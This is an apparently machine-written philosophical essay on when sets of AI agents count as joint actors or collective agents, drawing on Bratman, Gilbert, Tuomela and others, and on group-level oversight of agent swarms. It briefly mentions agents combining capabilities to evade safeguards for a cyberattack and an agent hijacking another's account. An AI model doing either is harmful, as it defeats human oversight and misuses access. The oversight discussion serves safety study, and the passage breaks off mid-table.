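# When a Set of AI Agents Counts as a Collective Agent: Joint Action, Common Knowledge and Group-Level Oversight

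## Acting side by side, acting together, and being one agent

A collective agent is a set of agents that is itself an agent, with its own goals and view of the world. The usual human examples are corporations, churches, trade unions and states. Philosophers and game theorists have long argued over what distinguishes such a set from a collection of individuals. The question now matters in practice because companies run many AI agents (programs that use software tools to pursue a task over many steps), often in contact with one another.

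Suppose a developer runs several hundred agents, and the logs show that many of them did much the same thing within the same hour. The developer, or a regulator who reads the logs later, has to decide whether to examine each agent separately or treat the set as a unit. The similarity alone does not settle this, because the agents may all have received the same input, reacted to one another, or agreed on a plan.

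After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, another AI developer, in July 2026, CBS News described a swarm as a group of AIs that work together towards a shared goal (*What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*). This description is reasonable, but applying it requires already knowing that the goal is shared. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) raise a more technical version of the same concern, that several simple agents might inadvertently form a collective agent whose capabilities and goals differ from those of every member.

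### Three grades of togetherness

People are scattered about a park when it starts to rain, and they all run to a central shelter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* introduces its subject with this case, which the philosopher John Searle devised. The runners' behaviour is correlated because the same rain prompts them all to run. It is also slightly interdependent because they take care not to collide. A response is interdependent when an agent chooses it because of what another agent does or will probably do, and the agents need not share an aim. Correlated and interdependent behaviour together make up the lowest of three grades.

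If the same people made exactly the same movements as members of a dance company performing in that park, they would be engaged in joint action, the middle grade. For Searle, the difference is that each dancer intends to run as part of something that "we" are doing. An observer who recorded only positions and speeds could not tell the dancers from the picnickers, and a developer who has only a record of outward actions may have the same problem. Not everyone accepts that intention must mark the difference. The encyclopedia mentions polluters whose combined actions cause severe environmental damage that none of them intends, and it leaves open whether they cause it jointly.

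The highest grade is the collective agent, and agents can act jointly without forming one. Two agents carrying a table upstairs act jointly by almost anyone's standard if each intends that the two of them carry it and adjusts its grip and pace to the other's. But nothing about the pair determines what it would do if the staircase were blocked, or what it aims at once the table is in place. One can only ask what each carrier would do and whether the two would find a new plan.

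The philosopher Philip Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, gives the example of strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. In his view, they act together but are not one agent, because no fact about the group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft on the sand. An agent needs more than this, but not much more. Pettit does not count a sunflower that turns with the sun as an agent, but he does count a simple robot that finds toppled bottles on a table and stands them up, because the robot registers each bottle's size and position and adjusts its movements to suit.

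It is doubtful that every collective agent is also a case of joint action by all its members, so the grades may not form a ladder. The encyclopedia describes a graduate student in physics whose funding exists because the United States wants to win the space race. If the United States is an agent, the student is one of its constituents, but the student cares only about a career and a mortgage and takes no part in the race as a shared undertaking. Jørgensen and colleagues go further and count a market as a possible candidate for collective agency, even though its buyers and sellers do not have the same objectives. On such a view, an overseer cannot rule out a collective agent just by finding no joint action.

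### Intentions, responses and knowledge

The criteria for the upper two grades use a few terms, most of which come from work on human beings. Applied to software, "intends" and "believes" refer here to states that play the same role in producing behaviour as human intentions and beliefs do, whatever else those states may or may not involve.

An *intention* is a commitment to an end that leads to planning. According to the philosopher Michael Bratman, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who intends an end works out the necessary means and the steps that would help. An agent that intends to move a database to a new server by Friday looks for a quiet hour, checks the disk space and turns down a job that would tie up the server at that time. An agent that merely rates the move as desirable doesn't have to do any of this.

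A *best response* is a choice that gives an agent the highest payoff it can get, taking as fixed what the others do. Suppose Liz and Robert have lost each other in a department store with four floors, and all that either cares about is finding the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) takes the example from the economist Thomas Schelling. If Liz goes to the second floor, Robert's best response is the second floor. Write u(a, b) for Robert's payoff when he chooses a and Liz chooses b. His choice a₀ is then a best response to b₀ if

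u(a₀, b₀) ≥ u(a, b₀) for every choice a open to him.

Where the outcome is uncertain, the payoff is an expected one.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each agent, in which no agent would do better by changing its own choice alone. In the department store, it is an equilibrium for both spouses to go to the same floor, whichever of the four floors that is. The definition doesn't determine which of these equilibria they will reach.

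It also leaves open whether the agents want the same thing and whether the outcome is good. The encyclopedia retells David Hume's case of two farmers who need each other's help at harvest and whose crops ripen at different times. The farmer whose corn ripens later expects no help once the other's corn is in, so she gives none, and a good part of both crops rots. Neither farmer could do better by changing strategy unless the other changed too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines the field as the study of how rational players' interactions produce outcomes that perhaps none of them intended.

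What agents know about one another is separate from what they choose. A fact is *mutual knowledge* in a group when everyone in the group knows it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every student arrives in class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. When one student says it aloud, the fact becomes *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If E(p) means "everyone in the group knows p", then mutual knowledge is E(p) alone, and common knowledge is the infinite series E(p), E(E(p)), E(E(E(p))) and so on.

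The extra levels of knowledge can change what people do. Suppose two diners at a picnic, Ann and Beth, have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not her own, so both know that somebody is messy. The cook announces that at least one person has sauce on her face and says that he will keep ringing a bell until everyone who is messy has wiped it off. At the first ring nobody moves. Ann then reasons that if her own face were clean, Beth would have seen only clean faces, realized that she was the messy one, and wiped her face at the first ring. Beth did not move, so Ann's face must be dirty. Beth reasons in the same way, and at the second ring both reach for a napkin. The announcement made a difference, even though both already knew it was true, because before it neither could be sure that the other knew. Whether real agents can ever attain the full, unending series of levels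 is disputed.

A *membership belief* is an agent's belief that it belongs to a particular group, together with its beliefs about who else belongs. If eight agents review code for the same project, one might have a list of the other seven, while another does identical work with no sign that any other reviewer exists. The second agent has no membership belief, although anyone listing the reviewers would include it. Philosophers disagree over whether an agent like this can take part in joint action. Salomone-Sehr thinks theorists have been too quick to rule out unknowing participation.

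### Four test cases

Four short scenarios will help compare the criteria. Each specifies what the agents do and know, but leaves open how to classify them.

In the *common trigger* case, forty trading agents belonging to different firms subscribe to the same market signal. The signal crosses a threshold at 10:02, and all forty sell. None observes the others or estimates what they will do. Each would have sold at the same moment if it had been the only agent in the market.

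In an example of *mutual adjustment*, two agents are each steering a cart through a warehouse when the carts meet head-on in an aisle. Each agent predicts the other's path and changes course to avoid it, but both pick the same side, so both change course again. Each agent's moves depend on what it expects the other to do, but its only goal is to get its own cart to the far end, and it has no stake in where the other cart goes.

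In *open conflict*, two agents have administrator rights on one server, and each has the task of keeping sole control of it. Each revokes the other's credentials, shuts down the other's processes and repairs the damage to its own. Each keeps a detailed model of its opponent and picks the best response to what that model predicts. Both read a public log that records every move, and each can see that the other reads it. So it is common knowledge between them that there are two of them, that they are fighting, and what goal each has.

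The last case is *team*. Four agents receive the job of moving a company's records to a new system. They write a plan that assigns copying to one agent, testing to another, rewriting old queries to a third and documentation to the fourth. All four can read the plan. When testing falls behind, the agent that has finished copying takes over part of it, and the four update the plan.

### What it means to oversee a group

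Group-level oversight means evaluating, monitoring, limiting or stopping a set of agents as a unit, in addition to doing so for each member. Evaluating the set means testing what its members can do in combination before deploying them together. Monitoring it means reading the messages between agents as well as each agent's own record. Limiting it can mean capping how many agents run at once, giving the whole set a single budget for computing time, or restricting which agents may exchange messages. Stopping it means halting every member, including those that have done nothing wrong individually.

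That last point is a real drawback, and it is one reason to want a more selective trigger than the presence of many agents. But checks on single agents can miss some harms. Jørgensen and colleagues cite work on agents that might combine individually harmless capabilities to get round safeguards and carry out a cyberattack, and on competing agents that rapidly exhaust a resource they all depend on, each acting rationally from its own point of view. The attack looks like something a group does. Exhausting the resource may be nobody's project, yet someone responsible for the system would want to prevent both. Overseers also have little capacity to waste on monitoring the wrong unit. Matt Chessen of the research organisation RAND told CBS News that the capabilities of such swarms are already ahead of people's ability to monitor, supervise and evaluate them.

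There are five competing positions on where to draw the line between acting side by side, acting together and being one agent. Bratman and those who follow him hold that agents act jointly when each intends that they do the thing together and their intentions and plans interlock in the right way. Searle, and the philosopher Raimo Tuomela in his later work, hold that ordinary individual intentions are not enough and that members must take up the group's standpoint and act on the basis of what "we" are doing. Pettit holds that an organised group can be an agent in its own right, provided it has procedures for pursuing its goals as circumstances change. Jørgensen and colleagues call a set a collective agent when treating it as one rational, goal-directed agent successfully predicts its behaviour, whatever its members' inner states. The fifth position is that overseers should act on harmful interaction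 whether or not a collective agent is behind it.

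## First view: joint action rests on intentions that interlock

John Searle's 1990 paper "Collective Intentions and Actions" gave the term "collective intentionality" its present meaning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*. The paper compares picnickers running for shelter with dancers who do the same as part of a piece. On Searle's account, a dancer intends to reach the shelter because of a further intention, which the dancer would express as "we are performing this part of the piece".

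A simpler analysis would treat this further intention as an ordinary one accompanied by beliefs about other people. Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller had proposed such an analysis two years earlier. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, a group member intends to do her part in an undertaking and believes that the conditions for its success hold. She also believes that this is common belief in the group. Common belief is like common knowledge, except that it may be false.

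Searle replied by imagining a class of business-school graduates who have all learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand, which says that people benefit everyone by pursuing their own interests. Each graduate sets out to get rich, intending to play a part in helping humanity by doing so. Each knows that the others have the same intention and that they know this about one another. Tuomela and Miller's conditions seem to hold, yet the graduates are not acting together, because each pursues the aim independently of the others.

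In a second version of the story, the graduates meet before they leave and make a solemn pact to help humanity by each pursuing his own interests. Their careers may go exactly as before, but Searle holds that each graduate is now doing his share of something they have undertaken together. This pair of cases is more informative than the pair in the park, because both the graduates' outward behaviour and their beliefs about one another's aims can be the same in the two versions.

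Searle concluded that "we intend" does not reduce to "I intend", even with beliefs about the others' intentions added. He still held that society consists of nothing but individuals, and that a "we-intention" is a state of one person's mind rather than a group's. A person can have one by mistake. For example, someone who stops to help with a stalled car may think "we are pushing the car" while the other person is only stretching his calves against it.

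### What Searle leaves open

Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, accepts that intentions belong to individuals but doubts that cooperation needs a special kind of intention. He imagines someone pushing a car when a second person comes to help. The first person now believes that the second means to push too, accepts the help, and intends to push the car with him. Ludwig finds it implausible that the first person has also switched to a different type of intention. It is simpler to suppose that only the content of the intention has changed.

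Ludwig also describes three inmates of widely separated institutions, each of whom dreams that an angel has assigned them a part in blowing up the Golden Gate Bridge with unknown accomplices. All three escape, happen to plant their explosives on the same day, and destroy the bridge. Each has an intention of the kind Searle describes, as Ludwig understands him, and the intentions fit one another, but the three do not intentionally destroy the bridge together. According to Ludwig, this is because the dreams give none of them any way of thinking about the other two, so their intentions are not about the group that actually destroys it.

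Zaibert is harsher, arguing in *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality* that Searle's paper offers at best an account of collective actions, not of collective intentions. Two people might both think "we will spend the afternoon together" while one has the beach in mind and the other the library. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Searle does not say what more they need for their intentions to fit together. This is a serious gap for anyone examining software, because an unanalysed "we" in each agent gives an investigator very little to look for.

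### Bratman's conditions

Bratman's answer builds on his view of an individual intention as a commitment that leads to planning. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, he explains that such plans are partial. For example, someone who plans to visit a sister in Boston can leave open how to get from the airport to her house. A rational planner is under pressure to fill plans in, keep them consistent with one another, and not reopen them without new information. Bratman conjectures that these same pressures will produce cooperation if ordinary plans have the right content about other people.

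Bratman developed the idea in the papers "Shared Cooperative Activity" (1992) and "Shared Intention" (1993), and in the book *Shared Agency* (2014). His conditions for acting together vary slightly between these works. He offers them as jointly sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary. If a set of agents meets them all, an overseer therefore has good grounds for calling what they do joint action, but a set that fails to meet one might still be acting jointly in some other way.

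For two people to paint a house together, each must intend that *they* paint it. Intending only to do one's own share is too weak, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with two people out walking. Someone who intends merely to walk at a certain pace could trip a companion without going against that intention. Aiming at the same outcome is not enough either. *Planning for Collective Agency* describes two strangers who each independently set out to paint the same large bridge red, with neither taking part in the other's project.

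Each painter must also intend that the job get done partly through the other's intention to do it. Bratman illustrates this with what he calls the "mafia sense" of going somewhere together. A gangster intends that the two of us go to New York, and plans to get me there by throwing me into the trunk of his car. My own intentions play no role in his plan, so we don't share an intention to travel. We still wouldn't share one if I were planning to do the same to him.

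The painters' subplans must *mesh*, meaning that they can all be carried out together. If one painter plans to paint the whole house green and the other plans to paint it all purple, they do not share an intention to paint it. The subplans needn't be identical. One painter can choose the brushes while the other decides where to start. The painters can also have different reasons, just as members of rival parties can pass a law together, each for reasons that the other rejects.

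Bratman requires each painter to intend that their plans mesh, so plans that mesh by luck are not enough. Ludwig gives an example that shows why. Two painters both want to use a certain brand of paint, but each wrongly believes that the other will insist on a rival brand. So each secretly empties the other's can and refills it with the brand they both prefer. The whole house ends up in that paint, as both intended. Ludwig concludes that they may well have painted the house together intentionally, but did not together intentionally use that brand. The same two agents can therefore act jointly under one description of what they do and separately under another.

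Another condition concerns what each painter expects. The philosopher David Velleman objected that I can intend only what I take to be mine to settle, and whether *we* paint the house is not mine alone to settle. Bratman replies that each painter's intention will persist only as long as the other's does, perhaps because the work is no fun alone, the ladder needs two people, or the painters have exchanged promises. If I know this, I can be fairly confident that you will keep to the plan if I do, and that our intentions will then lead to a painted house. The condition excludes a painter who expects the other to drop out, or who would carry on regardless. It is less clear whether treating a partner's choices as something to predict, much as one predicts the weather, is compatible with acting together. Bratman thinks it is, because predicting what someone will freely do does not make them less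 free.

All of this must be common knowledge or at least, in Bratman's more recent wording, "to a large extent out in the open". This condition excludes painters who hide their intentions from each other, although not everyone agrees that joint action needs so much openness.

Finally, the painters must respond to each other while they work. Bratman's 1992 paper adds this requirement, as Gold and Sugden (2007) describe in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*. Two people may settle their roles completely in advance and then carry them out with no further contact, which Bratman calls "pre-packaged cooperation". Their planning may have been a shared cooperative activity, but the execution is not. Singers in a duet, by contrast, keep adjusting to each other. Bratman also requires that, in at least some circumstances, each would help the other if a new problem came up. Hoffman (2003), in *A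 Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists this commitment to mutual support as one of three defining features, along with mutual responsiveness and commitment to the joint activity.

Bratman accepts that most of this may be tacit. The painters may consciously think no more than "we're doing this together", provided that they are disposed to keep track of each other's plans and to react with something like "oh darn it!" when they fail to support those plans. This makes the account easier to apply to software, since an investigator can test for a disposition without finding a sentence that states it.

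### List and Pettit's shorter definition

Christian List and Philip Pettit gave a more compact definition in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. According to them, a collection of individuals jointly intends to promote a goal when four conditions hold:

- *Shared goal:* each intends that they, the members of a more or less salient collection, together promote the goal.
- *Individual contribution:* each intends to do an allotted part in a more or less salient plan for achieving it.
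- *Interdependence:* each forms these intentions at least partly because of a belief that the others form them too.
- *Common awareness:* each believes that the other three conditions hold, believes that the others believe this, and so on.

List and Pettit's definition resembles Bratman's, but the two differ on some cases. List and Pettit mention each member's part explicitly, whereas Bratman expects it to follow from the intention that we do the thing, together with the pressure to find means. Their interdependence concerns why the members form their intentions, while Bratman's concerns whether those intentions would persist. An agent that joined a project because others were joining, but would now finish it even if they all left, could therefore satisfy List and Pettit's definition and still fail Bratman's condition.

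List and Pettit also say nothing about members responding to one another during the work, so pre-packaged cooperation can meet their definition, although Bratman does not count it as shared cooperative activity. Their definition is therefore a better fit for an operation in which a thousand agents are each assigned a part in a plan and never exchange a message. Its looser wording about a "salient" collection also helps, since a member need not be able to name the others. Joint intention is only one part of their theory of group agents, though, and they hold that a group can have a joint intention without being an agent.

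### How AI researchers turned the view into specifications

Around 1990, researchers in artificial intelligence began to write down the requirements for joint action in logic. A philosopher can leave readers to judge what a cooperative painter would do next, but a programmer who wants two robots to paint a house has to specify it.

Hector Levesque, Philip Cohen and José Nunes published the best-known version of this view in 1990, and Cohen and Levesque developed it in "Teamwork" (1991). They start with a single agent, which has a *persistent goal* to achieve p if it believes that p is not yet true, wants p to become true, and will go on wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p can never be true, or that q, its reason for wanting p, no longer holds.

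The obvious extension to a team would be for every member to have the persistent goal p. But then a member who discovered that p was impossible could drop the goal and walk away, while its teammates worked on in ignorance. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes closed this gap with the *joint persistent goal*. A team has one when:

1. it is common belief in the team that p is not yet true;
2. it is common belief that every member wants p to become true;
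3. until it becomes common belief that p is true, that p is impossible or that q no longer holds, it remains common belief that every member has p as a *weak goal*.

A member has the weak goal in either of two situations. It may still be pursuing p in the ordinary way, or it may have found out privately that p is achieved, impossible or pointless, in which case it must aim to make this common belief in the team. A member who learns that the job is over can therefore stop working on p, but it remains committed to the team until it has told the others.

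Cohen and Levesque used the example of a convoy. Drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate through signs and the rules of the road, and they can turn off without explaining themselves to anyone. In a convoy, a driver who turns off without telling the others has let them down. Bratman's conditions do not themselves include a duty to tell the others. If one of his painters privately gives up, the shared intention lapses, and whether the painter should have said something is a separate question. Cohen and Levesque's joint persistent goal is stricter because it includes this duty, which is reasonable when the members are machines that cannot see one another's faces.

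It includes little, however, about how to divide the work. Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus addressed this in 1996 with a revised theory of *SharedPlans*, which they intended to capture the features that Bratman required of shared cooperative activity. A group with a SharedPlan has a *recipe*, a set of actions and constraints that together amount to doing the job. Each action in the recipe falls either to one member, who needs an individual plan for it, or to a subgroup, which needs its own SharedPlan. This structure can repeat at as many levels as the job requires.

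Members can be committed to a job before they know every step of the recipe or have settled who will do what, as long as they are also committed to working these out. Grosz and Kraus distinguished between intending *to* do something, which applies only to an agent's own actions, and intending *that* something come about, which extends to a teammate's success. The second attitude explains why one member avoids using a resource that another needs and offers help without being asked. In their theory, a group can also contract out an action to an agent outside the plan.

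### An example with two software agents

Two agents, A and B, have to translate a twelve-chapter equipment manual from English into Spanish by five o'clock. They keep a plan in a file that both can read and edit. A takes chapters 1 to 6 and B takes the rest.

The goal of each agent's plan is to get the whole manual translated, and each relies on the other to pursue that goal too. A could instead have taken over B's account, replaced B's instructions, and used B as a tool to produce chapters 7 to 12. The manual would still get translated, but, as in the car trunk example, the two would not be acting jointly.

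By one o'clock, A has been translating "valve" as *válvula*, and B has been using *llave*. Both words are possible, but the customer wants one term throughout, so the subplans no longer mesh. B notices, proposes *válvula*, and corrects its own chapters. A finishes early and takes over chapter 12. Neither agent would continue alone, because half a manual is useless to the customer. Each occasionally checks that the other is still working.

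A and B haven't decided what to do about the labels on the diagrams, so in Grosz and Kraus's terms their plan is partial, and both are committed to completing it. They hire a third agent to translate the labels. It receives a list of words and returns a translated list without learning that there is a manual. It contributes to the result but doesn't share the plan, so on this view it is not a party to the joint action. An overseer who counted every agent that exchanged messages with A or B would wrongly include it.

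At three o'clock the customer writes to B alone to say that the product has been withdrawn, so there is no longer any reason to translate the manual. If B had only an individual goal, it could stop and take another job, leaving A to translate for two more hours. With a joint persistent goal, B has to tell A and make sure the message has arrived. The difference between the two kinds of goal shows when something goes wrong and only one agent knows. It would be easy to miss in a record of the morning's work, when a pair with individual goals and a pair with a joint one might do all the same things.

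### Does "we" already presuppose joint action?

Bratman explains joint action partly by each person's intention that *we* do something. If "we paint the house" already means that we paint it as a joint action, the explanation is circular. Searle raised a version of this objection against attempts to include cooperation in the content of an ordinary intention.

Bratman's defence is to describe the activity neutrally. Two people who happen to take the same plane to Boston travel "together" without sharing any intention, and each participant in a joint action intends to act together only in this weak sense. The remaining conditions then add what is needed for acting together in the stronger sense, which involves a shared intention.

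Ludwig's study of grammar supports the defence. "We translated the manual" has two readings. On one of them, each of us produced a translation of our own. With G for the group and T(e) for "e is a translating of the manual", that reading is roughly

for each x in G, there is an e such that T(e) and x is the only agent of e.

On the other reading, there was a single translation and we all had a hand in it:

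there is an e such that T(e), each x in G is an agent of e, and nobody outside G is.

The two formulas differ mainly in the order of "each" and "there is". The second attributes nothing to the group and mentions no shared intention. Polluters who together ruin a lake could satisfy a sentence of the same form without intending to ruin it. So an agent can intend that *we* translate the manual, in the collective sense, without already using the concept that Bratman wants to explain.

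This seems to be enough for most work given to software. Several agents can translate a manual, move a set of records or search a network whether or not they know about one another. It works less well for activities that seem joint by definition, such as negotiating a treaty or playing chess, where it is hard to say what the neutral version would be. For a we-intention, Ludwig also required each member to intend the group to act on a plan that they all share, although the plan can be quite abstract.

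### Can a language-model agent intend anything?

The specifications of the 1990s suited agents whose programmers could write goals and plans into them as explicit data. A language-model agent receives its task as text and produces text, some of which other software carries out. It may write "I will translate chapters 7 to 12" because sentences like that tend to follow tasks like the one it was given. Writing the sentence does not ensure that the agent will act on it an hour later.

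A more principled doubt rests on a view Ludwig shares with Searle, that a mental state must be either conscious or a disposition to produce, among other things, conscious states. Ludwig uses this principle to argue against group minds, but it would apply equally to programs. Anyone who accepts it and believes that language models are not conscious must conclude that these models have no intentions and so cannot share any.

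The functional reply is that anything that does an intention's job is enough. For Bratman, an intention leads an agent to work out how to do what it intends, rule out conflicting options, and avoid reconsidering without new information. He also allows that different psychological mechanisms might satisfy his conditions. He was writing about human beings, and counting a text file and a language model as such a mechanism goes a step further. But if B's plan file leads it to look for a way of handling the diagrams, turn down a job that would take up the same hours, and keep to its chapters when an irrelevant email arrives, it is hard to see what an overseer would gain by denying that B intends to finish them. B's behaviour would be just as organised even if the denial were true in some deeper sense.

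Werner (2025), in *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence*, an essay adapted from earlier work, describes Cohen and Levesque's theory as perhaps the best-known attempt to formalise intentions, but considers it flawed. In his own architecture, each agent has an intentional state, tied to its strategies and its information about the world, and a representation of other agents' intentional states. This representation matters for Bratman's view because an agent with a stable plan but no representation of its partner's plan could intend to do its own chapters, but could not intend that the manual get done through its partner's intention.

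Troquard (2025), in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, tries to do without shared intention altogether. He builds group action out of assistance. Write E_i(p) for "agent i brings it about that p" and A_j(p) for "agent j tries to bring it about that p". Agent i then successfully assists j in achieving p when

E_i(A_j(p) → p) and A_j(p).

Agent i assists agent j when j tries to achieve p and i brings it about that if j tries, p comes true. Neither needs to have achieved p individually. In this logic, an outside observer judges from an agent's behaviour whether it is trying, so nobody has to settle what goes on inside the agent. A group acts cohesively when the right pattern of assistance holds among its members or subgroups. For example, when three people lift a piano, each helps the other two.

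Troquard's approach avoids the doubt about machine intentions, but its most permissive form counts too many groups as acting together. In that form, a group of two can be cohesive when only one member helps the other. If A noticed that B was short of computing time and freed some up, the two could count as bringing about the translation as a group, even if B had never heard of A. Bratman's conditions exclude this case because B has no intention that involves A. Troquard lets the system's designer decide which patterns of assistance to accept, so a designer could require the help to be mutual. Even then, two agents might help each other without either having a plan for what they do together.

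It therefore seems better to keep the requirement of intentions and read it functionally, as a claim about how the agents would behave if conditions changed. An investigator can check this by experiment as well as by reading logs. One could give A and B a plan with a missing step, offer B a more attractive task halfway through, or change A's half of the plan and see whether B adjusts its own. A plan file alone is weak evidence, because an agent can write a plan and ignore it.

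The reply also changes what the investigator has to examine. In many systems the plan persists because other software stores it and feeds it back to the model at each step, so the intention belongs to the model and that software together. If the file drops out of the text that B's model receives, B may immediately stop acting on it, and the two agents may no longer share an intention they shared a few hours earlier.

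## Second view: members must take the group's standpoint

Suppose B loses its plan file and stops translating. A is worse off, but Bratman's conditions do not imply that B owed A anything. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks such an account omits the most important feature of acting together, which is that the parties have a commitment to one another that none of them can end alone.

Raimo Tuomela also came to think that private intentions are not enough, however well they fit together. He looked for the missing element in members' reasons for acting, while the economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden looked for it in how members work out what to do.

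### Joint commitment

Gilbert (1990), in *Walking Together*, imagines Sue Jones out walking alone when Jack Smith starts walking beside her. Each would like to know the other better, and both want to go on walking side by side. They are still not out for a walk together, since each may suspect that the other would rather be alone. Gilbert thinks something would be missing even if their wishes were common knowledge. To show what it is, she asks what happens if Jack absent-mindedly draws ahead.

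If Jack and Sue were on a walk together, Sue could call out "Jack!" with some impatience, or catch up and tell him to slow down. Both would understand that she was entitled to make these mild rebukes, so Jack would have an obligation to notice the gap between them and do something about it. If they had only matching wishes that both knew about, Sue might badly want to call out but feel she had no right to interfere.

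Prudence cannot explain the obligation. Jack would be foolish to lose company that he wants, but his foolishness does not entitle Sue to complain. Gilbert also doubts that the obligation is a moral one. Jack may or may not believe that he has a moral duty to promote their happiness, and she thinks that even someone without the concept of moral duty could probably go for a walk with another person. The obligation is not explained by Jack and Sue telling each other their goals either. Each can then predict more confidently what the other will do, but falsifying a prediction does not by itself break an obligation.

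Gilbert thinks a slightly different conversation would be enough. Jack asks Sue whether she would mind if he joined her, and she says she would like some company. Each has now expressed readiness to accept, jointly with the other, the goal of walking in one another's company. Once both have done this in conditions of common knowledge, they form what Gilbert calls a *plural subject* of that goal. She describes it as a pool of wills dedicated as one to the goal.

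Gilbert's walkers each offer a commitment that takes effect only when everyone has offered one, so all become committed at the same moment. From then on, no one can release himself, and each owes the others his part and has a right to theirs. In an exchange of promises, by contrast, each person makes a separate commitment.

Drawing ahead is a small lapse. In the later paper *Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert considers a walker, José, who stops, and says his companion Marta has the standing to demand that he continue and to rebuke him if he doesn't. Gilbert treats this standing and José's obligation to Marta as the same relation described in two ways. By the same reasoning, leaving without a word is wrong because the walker decides alone something that was for the two of them to decide. If José had said that he needed to get home and Marta had agreed, they would have ended the commitment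 together and she would have no complaint.

The commitment also gives each member a reason that does not depend on what that member wants. Sue can reason, "We are trying to walk side by side, Jack is drawing ahead, and I can best help by telling him to slow down." She can conclude that she should tell him without any premise about her own wishes. In Bratman's account, by contrast, each walker must personally intend that the two of them walk together.

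Plural subjects can have beliefs and rules as well as goals. After Jack and Sue have agreed that the weather is terrific, Sue can tell a friend who complains of the heat that "we think it's great". If Jack has let Sue choose every turning and then takes over at a fork, she can object. Gilbert identifies social groups in general with plural subjects. She accepts that economic classes often fall outside her account, and is unsure whether a country's whole population fits it.

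### Do the obligations belong to the action itself?

Bratman replied to Gilbert in *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*. He agrees that an adequate account should cover both the obligations and the psychology, but he wants to keep them separate. He thinks individual planning can entirely account for shared intention, without an irreducible joint commitment that already contains obligations.

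Obligations would usually be present anyway, because people who plan together rely on one another and often invite that reliance. Someone who drops out may therefore do the other a moral wrong. Gilbert allows that even if Jack and Sue merely have matching goals, Jack might complain, "You should have realized that I might rely on you." But she thinks a real walking companion could be much blunter, because he could appeal to an understanding between them.

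A harder case for Gilbert is two runners who agree before setting out that either may turn off at any point without explanation. They then match each other's pace for an hour, and each waits while the other ties a shoe. They seem to be running together, although neither could rebuke the other for leaving. Gilbert could answer that they have jointly agreed to let either one leave, so a runner who turns off has the other's consent in advance. This is a fair answer, but it means that an observer cannot tell whether they are running together by asking whether one could complain if the other left. The observer has to look for some other obligation, such as waiting while the other ties a shoe.

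People can also be jointly committed to doing something that none of them intends to do. Suppose two housemates agree to paint the kitchen on Saturday, and each privately decides not to turn up. They are jointly committed on Gilbert's account, and each could reproach the other, but on Bratman's account they share no intention to paint. Their intentions are a better guide than their commitment to whether the kitchen will get painted.

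In a later paper, *Shared intention and personal intentions*, Gilbert makes obligation one of three criteria that an account of shared intention should meet, and argues that accounts built from personal intentions have trouble meeting them. *Intuitions about Joint Commitment* asked untrained participants about carefully controlled scenarios. The responses suggested possible links between commitment and joint action, but did not support the claim that commitment is essential, at least from the agents' own point of view. The paper concludes that intuitions may be a poor basis for theories of joint action, even when they come from a large sample. This is a particular problem for Gilbert, since her argument starts from our sense of when a rebuke is in order. It also makes it risky for an overseer to rule out joint action merely because the agents owe each other nothing, though it doesn't show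 that Bratman is right.

### What a member must believe

*We-intentions* (Tuomela and Miller 1988) gives the analysis that Searle criticized with his example of the business-school graduates. On this analysis, a member of a group intends to do its part of a joint action, believes that the conditions for success hold, including that enough of the other members will do their parts, and believes that this is common belief.

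For a group of two, Gold and Sugden write the core of the analysis as a series in which player 1 intends to do action A₁, believes that player 2 will do A₂, believes that player 2 believes that player 1 will do A₁, and so on.

The analysis assumes that the agent is a member of G without listing the belief that it is. But an agent can hardly intend to do its part of X, understood as a part, without some such belief. It has to believe that several agents are doing X and that it is one of them, and have some idea of which part is its own. It also needs a view about whether enough of the others will do their parts and about what they believe, though it doesn't need to know their names. If B had received only the instruction "translate chapters 7 to 12", it could have produced the same Spanish text with none of these beliefs.

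Agents can acquire we-intentions without making an agreement. In *We-intentions revisited* (2005), Tuomela describes a "Bulletin Board View". For example, a notice might ask who will help clean the park on Saturday, with space for signatures that everyone can read. The people who sign rely on a shared understanding of what the notice and the signatures mean, but they don't need an earlier joint intention to form this one. They also end up intending outright to take part, rather than only if others do. A file in which software agents claim tasks could work the same way.

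In his later work, Tuomela distinguished acting in the *we-mode* from acting in the *I-mode*. Someone in the I-mode can promote a group's goal, even for the group's sake. The we-mode has three further requirements. Each member must act for a group reason, which means doing its part because the group has accepted the goal. The members must succeed or fail together, so none can count the goal as achieved for itself alone. They must also be collectively committed to the goal.

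A could take over Chapter 12 of the equipment manual in either mode. In the I-mode, it may do so because it wants a finished manual and this looks like the best way to get one. In the we-mode, it does so because "we" have undertaken to translate the manual and A is the one with time to spare. The log would be the same in both cases. But if A no longer cared about the manual, it would lose its reason to continue in the I-mode, while in the we-mode it would still have one as long as the group kept the goal.

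A member can take the group's standpoint even if the group has no mind over and above its members. Tuomela regards group agents as social constructions, in some respects even as fictions, and holds that their attitudes derive from those of their members.

### Asking what we should do

Tuomela also applied this distinction to games. His book on groups has a chapter on "we-reasoning" in game theory, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Social Ontology*. Bacharach, Sugden and others call a similar idea *team reasoning*, and they usually explain it with a game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose "high" or "low" without communicating, and receive these payoffs:

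| | Player 2: high | Player 2: low |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: high** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

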